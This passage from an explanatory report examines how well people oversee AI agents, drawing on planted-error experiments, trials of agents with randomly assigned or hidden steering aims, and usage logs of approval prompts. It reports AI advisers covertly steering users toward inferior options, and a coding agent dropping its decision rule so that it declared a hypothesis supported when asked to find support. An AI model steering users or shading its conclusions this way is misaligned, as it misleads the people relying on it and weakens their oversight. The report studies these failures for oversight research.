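The survey does show that remembering a decision is different from knowing where the reasons for it came from. The meal-kit analyst might remember that her report attributes the cancellations to price, and explain that they rose fastest among customers on the cheapest plan. If the agent supplied that explanation and she has forgotten that it did, she can pass any test of the report's contents and still mislead the board about whose judgement it is getting. She can do so without lying or getting any facts about the cancellations wrong. The board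 therefore can't find out who made a judgement just by asking for the reasons behind it, even if the reasons are good.

Confidence is no more informative. Participants rated theirs from 0, about as good as a coin toss, to 100, meaning they would stake their professional reputation on the result. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who went against it at least once averaged 73, so nobody could pick out the followers by how sure they were. The ratings don't show overconfidence, because both options were defensible every time. Wright reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people's decisions, but none suspected that the agent's views were random.

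### Persuaded, or just going along

Participants may have followed the agent because it convinced them or because agreeing was easier than thinking it through. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before giving it to Claude Code to implement. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two of the plan's decisions. The participant replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The participant may have been persuaded by a better argument or may have been tired.

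There is some evidence of going along. In 39% of decisions, KIberblick reports, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent gave its view before they had taken a side in 77% of decisions, and many of them probably had no view yet. It also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. (Interfaces that ask for the user's view first, or argue both sides, try to fix this.)

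A further trial could better separate the two explanations. Some agents could state a preference without giving reasons. If people followed these agents just as often, the arguments couldn't have mattered much. Researchers could also bring participants back a month later to make the same kind of decision on new data without an agent. People who had been convinced should mostly choose the same option as before, while people who had gone along with the agent should tend to return to their own habits.

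If the participants were persuaded, they could at least defend their choices, which is more reassuring than if they weren't thinking at all. But even then, they had judged one side's argument without weighing it against the other's. The assistant's leans were random, so an equally honest case for the opposite option would have persuaded many of the same people.

The agent in this trial had no reason to prefer the wrong answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim to steer people towards a worse option. The 233 participants rated four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after taking advice. One option was best by design, so the researchers could say that people had been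 misled. The steering advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Even so, between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. A user's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it isn't steering them.

### How far to trust the result

Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't try several analyses and report the most striking one. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to have come from small choices in the analysis. It would be a bigger worry for the borderline results, but the researchers reported that two of their four registered estimates fell short of significance, which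 they would be unlikely to do if they were selecting analyses for striking results. The finding that the leans predicted 82% of recommendations deserves the most caution because it was never part of the registered plan.

Another complication is that participants chose whether to use the agent. 新智元 reports that 11 of the 61 people recruited chose to work without it. Six of those 11 made serious mistakes in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The group without the agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. This comparison is weak evidence that the agent prevented serious mistakes, though it may well have. People who turn down an agent may differ in skill or in how they work, and 11 people is a very small group. Six out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of serious mistakes from about 23% to 83%.

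The 11 analysts who declined the agent don't bias the comparison between leans, because it includes only people who used the agent. But leaving them out does affect who the result applies to. If the people most resistant to AI advice were the ones who declined it, the 50 who used it were more easily swayed than analysts in general. Counting the 11 as unaffected by the lean would reduce the average effect from 72 points to about 59, which is still large for a lean chosen by coin flip.

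It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary work. Everyone did the same task on synthetic data, and the agent was told to argue for a side, which an ordinary agent may do less insistently. The participants knew statistics but not farming, and Wright suggests that seasoned farmers or board members might have been harder to sway. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect within the trial. With only 50 people, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Because it compared agents with different leanings, it also can't show whether a confident human colleague would have had as much influence.

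### Older evidence that people misreport influences

Psychologists have known for decades that people give poor accounts of what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often give whatever reason seems plausible, as an outside observer might, rather than recalling the real cause.

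The stockings case is clearer than the Greenfields trial in one respect, because the shoppers denied the influence when asked about it directly. But it may have been more reasonable for the analysts to be influenced, since being on the right is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings, whereas an agent's argument can be a good reason to prefer a method.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at the time on only about 13% of these trials. Many who didn't notice justified a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected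 face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The Greenfields participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, so they weren't choice-blind. The face experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice they never made. Researchers could use the same method on delegated work by showing an analyst a report with one of her decisions reversed and seeing whether she objects or defends the reversed decision.

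Estate agents are a closer comparison because they are professionals doing their own job. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had agents and students value a house after giving them different listing prices. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the listing price influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that it had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. Experience seems to have made the agents better at explaining their valuations but no less influenced by the listing price. KIberblick draws a similar parallel between the Greenfields trial and anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it.

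More recently, *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people remember where ideas and text came from. In the study, 184 people came up with ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate after using the chatbot, and least accurate when the work was mixed, for instance when the chatbot had supplied an idea and the person had written it up.

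Reports like the analyst's are usually mixed in this way, which makes the finding more worrying than if people had only forgotten who wrote a whole text. It also suggests a better survey than the Greenfields one. Researchers could give each analyst a list of arguments that the agent made first, that she typed first or that neither of them used, and ask her to sort them into those three groups. If she claimed the agent's arguments as her own much more often than the unused ones, she would be misattributing ideas to herself, and the wording of the question couldn't explain the result.

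### Many analysts with the same agent

In the trial, a new coin flip for each analyst meant that the leans roughly cancelled out across the group. But an agent on the market tends to favour the same options for everyone, and a lean matters more when thousands of people share it.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a shared agent could increase agreement between analysts. If analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four decisions, two picked at random would make the same four choices about 6% of the time (½⁴). Now suppose everyone has an agent with the same leanings, and each analyst makes the agent's choice 86% of the time on every decision, independently of the others. Two analysts would then agree on any one decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. More than half of all analysts (0.86⁴ ≈ 55%) would make all four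 of the agent's choices. A reader who saw so many separate studies use the same method would reasonably take this as a sign that the method was right, even though much of the agreement came from one model.

A narrower range of methods would matter in social science, where different teams' choices are important evidence of how solid a result is. When 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, their estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, with no human involved. If agents simply narrowed the range of methods, these runs should have shown it.

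Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams. Claude Code ran about 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with 16 for the average human team in the sample. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones. There was a hint of convergence on one outcome, an overall scale of support for social policy. Both agents seem to have built that scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

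This is good evidence that agents can analyse a dataset in more than one way, but weaker evidence about what happens when people use them. An agent can run 53 models and still recommend the same one whenever a board asks for a single figure. That may be why Claude Code looks so varied here but so predictable on the Greenfields task. The two studies also used different versions of the AI model.

Alizadeh and colleagues were more concerned by how the agents interpreted their estimates. When the agents were told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, because Claude Code left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. The estimates themselves barely moved, so a reviewer who compared only those would have found nothing wrong.

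The effect of shared leanings also depends on how many people use the same agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used coding agents regularly. Of those, 86% used Claude Code, or about one in six of all respondents. That is probably an overestimate for the profession, because the company recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude. But 39% of economists used coding agents, so the effect could appear in some fields well before others.

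Some shared tendencies in an assistant's answers have nothing to do with the question. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had an AI agent repeat analyses of the kind its own staff do. When asked for the average effects of features in a survey, the agent reported individual-level effects every time it worked in R and population-level effects when it worked in Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular library in each language. Either choice is defensible, but an analyst who prefers Python for unrelated reasons would get population-level effects without having chosen them.

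Nesta also had the agent redo a difference-in-differences study in which its own analysts had found that the data violated the method's core assumptions. The agent's modelling choices varied between runs and changed the main result by up to 100%, but it did not detect the violated assumptions in any run. Analysts relying on that agent could therefore disagree about the size of the effect while all making the same mistake.

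## Testing with planted errors

Planted errors are mistakes that researchers or managers insert on purpose to see whether people catch them. Whoever plants the errors knows where they are, so they can calculate a catch rate. Without planted errors, the meal-kit company can't count the errors its analyst misses, because nobody knows about them. People's reports of their own checking don't provide that count either. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources.

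To test the analyst and her colleagues this way, a researcher would:

1. Collect mistakes that the agent has really made, such as counting paused subscriptions as cancellations, and keep the ones an analyst could find with the material she has.
2. Make some errors silent and others visible, such as a query that stops with an error message. Analysts who fix the visible errors but miss the silent ones are relying on alarms.
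3. Mix the errors with correct work. Without it there is no false-alarm rate, and the analysts soon learn to distrust everything.
4. Hide the schedule, by choosing at random which reports contain an error and making those reports look like the rest.
5. Record what each analyst opened, ran and asked, as well as whether she found the error and whether she corrected it.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) followed several of these steps with 12 experts who had teaching experience. The experts rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't say they had altered any scores. They discarded eight of the 34 altered scores as unfair tests, for example because spotting the mistake took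 knowledge that wasn't in the video. The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining altered scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

The experts changed their ratings 21% of the time when they saw a planted wrong score, compared with 17% when the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without acting on it. But an expert who had rated the video correctly before seeing the AI's score had no reason to change the rating. To measure whether people correct errors, researchers have to plant them in work that will be sent out as it is unless someone fixes it.

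### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues set up their experiment that way. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, of the kind a gym's booking software might need. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The program had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

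In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. In the other two, a visible defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The order varied between participants. After the third task, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had turned out.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
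|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
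| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. That figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A company running a similar test would conclude that its staff were good or very poor at oversight depending on whether it planted only errors like the missing refunds or only errors like the back-to-back classes.

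In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. High confidence was understandable in general, because silent defects survived in only about a fifth of all the finished programs. But in the first three tasks, participants were almost as confident when they had missed the silent defect (4.12 on average) as when they had fixed it (4.30).

Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (*p* = 0.041), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The analyst may therefore become practised at using her agent without getting better at catching its mistakes.

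Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that spending more time would have helped participants catch it. Time also doesn't explain the differences between tasks. The billing task was the quickest on average and had the highest catch rate, while almost everyone missed the back-to-back classes in a task that took longer.

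The catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three. By then participants had seen their results, and one said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. The early rate is therefore closer to what to expect from unsuspecting users, while the later one shows how well people can do once they expect hidden errors. Some of the improvement may come from practice, though, since every participant got the feedback.

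### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check on the code beyond the required ones, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect.

In the billing task, if a member pays $50 and gets a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the agent's code gives $50. Rerunning the supplied example may not reveal this error. Testing a cancelled charge is a more thoughtful check, since the task requires handling cancellations, but the code does that correctly, so the test would miss the error. To find it, a participant has to test a charge together with a refund, or read the code closely enough to see what happens to refunds. Then they have to realise that $50 is wrong, fix the code and test it again.

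Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent defect through these stages. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- in 6, the participant did nothing beyond the compulsory checks
- in 23, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code
- in 5, they tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there
- in 5, they produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it
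- in 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it

In two-thirds of the misses, the participant never tested for anything that could go wrong with that particular task. Telling these participants to check more would not have helped most of them, because they were already checking. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the last three tasks than in the first three, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%.

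Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tested how AI agents cope with faulty tools, suggests caution about this. The agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked, so *d′* was about 2 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values. These figures may not carry over, because reviewing one's own code differs from noticing a faulty tool. Still, the agents did worse on plausible wrong values, which people also miss. The analyst would do better to ask for a specific test, such as how the cancellation rate changes if paused customers don't count.

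The researchers also hoped to detect poor oversight from physical signals, using smart glasses to track participants' gaze and a watch to record heart and breathing measures. Across all the silent defects, participants' eyes came to rest 147 times a minute during tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 167 during tasks where they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rate was higher during the task where they fixed it. The overall gap probably reflected differences in skill between people, so it could not be used to detect when a particular person's oversight was slipping.

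The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones either. Arousal mostly declined over the session as participants settled in, and averages over a whole task could hide a few seconds of alertness. Time spent not typing was more informative than any of these signals. Participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during that time.

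### Vigilance after a visible failure

People interviewed before the experiment described obvious failures that made them start checking again. The experiment suggests that this effect may not last. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This result is striking, but the 11 tasks came from only six participants. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from under 1% to about 41%. The gap between the two groups is just significant (*p* = 0.046) and holds after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

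The 9% catch rate is also odd if vigilance simply wore off. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure, so their catch rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped below it. A success straight after a failure may reassure people more than an ordinary success does, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers report that participants caught 40% of all the silent defects that came after a visible failure (combining the two groups gives 37%), so on average the failure made no difference.

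Anyone who plants errors should record what came just before each one. If a silent error follows an obvious blunder by the agent, the test may make people's checking look better than it is on an ordinary day.

### Puzzles with an AI that is wrong half the time

All of the programmers had the agent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes without it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people that included that comparison. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten cents seems like the obvious answer.

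Participants with AI could open a chat with ChatGPT next to each puzzle and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden prompts made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

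| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the AI misled people on 80% of the puzzles where they saw a wrong answer. Participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The randomised comparison is a better guide. A wrong AI lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points across all puzzles, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of those. If the AI had no effect on people who didn't open the chat, it cost those who did

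14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

On roughly a quarter of the puzzles where people opened the chat and the AI was wrong, it led them to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. That is still a lot, given that they only had to work out a short sum to catch the error.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers, so someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and then found that the AI agreed would also count as having surrendered.

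People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident.

One objection is that it is rational to follow a source that usually knows better. Shaw and Nave accept this, and their results support it. As with the raters in Shi and colleagues' study, average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people use the AI as they did here, they beat the 45.8% they scored alone whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. This AI was wrong half the time and still raised average accuracy to about 51%. Someone who just wants to solve more puzzles is therefore better off with the chat, even though people do worse when it gives a wrong answer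 than they do without AI.

### What money and feedback changed

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. Those who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%). Treated as catch rates and false-alarm rates, these figures give a *d′* of about 1.2 with payment and feedback and 0.3 without, so the paid group was better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

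Much of this may have come from people trying harder at the puzzles. Each participant solved one puzzle without AI, and payment and feedback raised accuracy on it from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where a wrong AI was available, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice, which left the paid group about 19 points below their accuracy without AI, compared with 12 points for the unpaid group.

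The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. The analyst's employer can reward her for accurate reports, but it can't tell her after each one whether the agent's definitions were right. If it could, the defect would not be silent. (Planting errors in live work and then revealing them is one way to provide some feedback.)

Twenty cents is not much, and neither the puzzles nor the programs had consequences outside the laboratory. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort, which is reasonable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that tested professionals on their own kind of work. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust,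 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Part of that gap arose because correct suggestions helped, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level without AI. Professional skill reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. These were simulations, so they can't show how much more carefully a doctor checks when a patient's treatment depends on the decision.

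### Losing "I don't know"

The analyst's data may not be enough to separate the effect of the price rise from that of the late deliveries, and a careful analyst would say so in the report. That is harder to do when an agent has neatly divided the effect between the two causes.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

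| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: participants also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among unpaid participants, those with AI answered more questions but got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the second experiment, the average confidence of those with AI was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it. Since the AI group got fewer answers right in total, its members must have missed some questions they would have got right on their own, as well as wrongly answering some they would have skipped.

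Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this design answers the objection about rational deference, because relying on a tool that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible. That holds if reliance is judged by its results, but it may still have been reasonable given what participants knew. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and nobody told them when an answer was wrong. When the researchers put the questions to three leading models, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer.

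The payment rule shows how much depends on this expectation. If a participant thinks an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it is worth

$0.10·*p* − $0.10·(1 − *p*) = $0.20·*p* − $0.10

on average, so answering pays whenever *p* is above one half. The paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. By their own estimate they were usually right to answer, and their mistake was to believe the AI.

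However, participants' behaviour suggests that they didn't entirely believe the AI was their best source. If they had, they should have consulted it at least as often when money depended on the answer. Instead, payment in the third experiment reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions and raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. Some people seem to have had doubts that they acted on only when a mistake cost them ten cents. A better test would first let participants watch the AI get film questions wrong. If they still almost never declined to answer, it would be hard to call their trust reasonable.

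### How often the assistant errs

In all of these experiments, the assistant was wrong far more often than people would tolerate at work. Four of the six programs started out defective, and half of the puzzle answers and nearly all of the film answers were wrong. Errors this frequent ought to make people warier. The programmers saw the agent fail openly, so their measured catch rate may be higher than it would be with an assistant that seldom fails.

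People may not respond to error rates as strongly as this argument assumes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Based on the tool's record alone, a bid would break even on average at $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. Actual bids fell from $0.27 to $0.21, less than a third of that drop. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people caught its errors.

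Error rates in real assistants vary from one component to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three systems that research a topic and write a report, each made up of several specialised agents. The share of sampled sentences with a mistake ranged from 0.9% for one search component's summaries to 70.8% for the "researcher" component of Nvidia's AI-Q. A planted-error test is most realistic if errors appear at the steps where the assistant actually makes them, and about as often.

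A study that matches a low error rate needs many tasks to measure how often people catch errors. With 71 silent defects, the programming experiment could estimate the overall catch rate only to within about 11 percentage points either way. If the agent had made a silent error in one task out of fifty, the researchers would have needed about 3,550 tasks to collect 71 errors, or nearly a hundred tasks for each participant.

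## Testing whether checking lasts over weeks of use

A single-session experiment measures only how well people check an assistant during that session. The meal-kit analyst's employer needs to know whether she still checks her agent after months of using it every working day.

A single session is a poor guide to whether people will keep checking an assistant's work over weeks. Participants look harder because the task is new and they know researchers are watching, and they don't see the assistant succeed often enough to relax. If the analyst's agent makes a serious error in one report out of fifty, she has a 67% chance of getting twenty reports in a row without one (0.98²⁰). Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, gave their programmers a defect in four tasks out of six. Those programmers caught more defects in the second half of the session, but that is no reason to expect the same in week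 ten.

### Why people might check less

People seem to check a machine less closely when it performs steadily. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the variable one.

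When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The decline therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, as the analyst always does. A study in which participants only check is likely to overstate how well they would check at work.

Attention also fades with time on a task, regardless of how the machine behaves. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes this from complacency, which comes from overestimating a system's competence. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. A night's sleep should relieve tiredness, but it won't correct an inflated opinion of the agent.

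People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial baggage images for targets. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. Later experiments traced most of the extra misses to a shift in criterion, meaning that people needed stronger evidence before they reported a target. Only one of seven remedies worked, and it fits this explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but also raised false alarms.

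Some of this shift is what an ideal reviewer would do. The earlier rule for the best cut-off, *β*\*, corresponds to a criterion of *c* = ln(*β*\*) ÷ *d′*. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the costs of misses and false alarms stay the same, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 should raise *c* by

ln(49 ÷ 9) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.85

A neutral reviewer who made this adjustment would go from catching 84% of errors to catching 56%, with no loss of skill or diligence.

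Some kinds of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The analyst might be good at spotting missing records, a mistake her agent often makes, and still overlook a changed definition, a kind of error she has never seen before.

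People may also miss rare errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. If the claim in their title is right, a changed criterion explains only some of the misses, since someone whose mind is wandering isn't applying any criterion.

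These experiments show that checking can decline quickly, but not whether it keeps falling over months, levels off or recovers each morning. In that time, people may also lose the skill they need to judge the assistant's work.

### What usage logs show

Companies that sell agents have records of months of real work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

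Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of the approval prompts they received. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

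This matches the division of labour in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). In that study, an AI model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

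One reading is that people stop overseeing. They tire of prompts, approve them by reflex and then switch them off. Anthropic favours another reading, that people change how they oversee. A new user approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The rejected plans fit the second reading because they suggest that people still object when they have a real choice.

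The analyst's case shows why that is only partly reassuring. She could reject three plans in a row and still miss how the agent defined a cancellation, if it chose the definition while writing a query. The classifier would probably label that choice an execution decision, if it detected the choice at all.

Logs can't decide between the two readings, because they don't include a count of the agent's errors. Here are three invented users, each over 100 turns:

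| | New user | Experienced, still catching errors | Experienced, missing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's bad decisions | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Bad decisions the user stops | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 30% |

Both experienced users would appear in the log as interrupting 9% of turns. The agent makes more mistakes with them because they give it harder work, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could explain part of the rise in interruptions. Not every interruption is a correction. In Anthropic's data, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so the agent may have needed less help.

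The comparison by experience also doesn't show how individual users changed. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have quit long before reaching that many sessions.

Acceptance rates are a similarly weak measure of whether people are checking. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones accepts 99.9% of commands, while someone who approves everything without reading it accepts 100%. With the same mix of commands, a 97% acceptance rate wouldn't prove carelessness, and most of the refused 3% would have to be safe commands.

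Sessions that the classifier rated as expert ended in verified success about twice as often as novice sessions, but this does not settle the matter either. The classifier rated expertise partly by what people asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so users who oversaw the agent closely were more likely to count as experts.

### Dangerous commands planted among the prompts

Anthropic came closer to answering this with a coding study that planted dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

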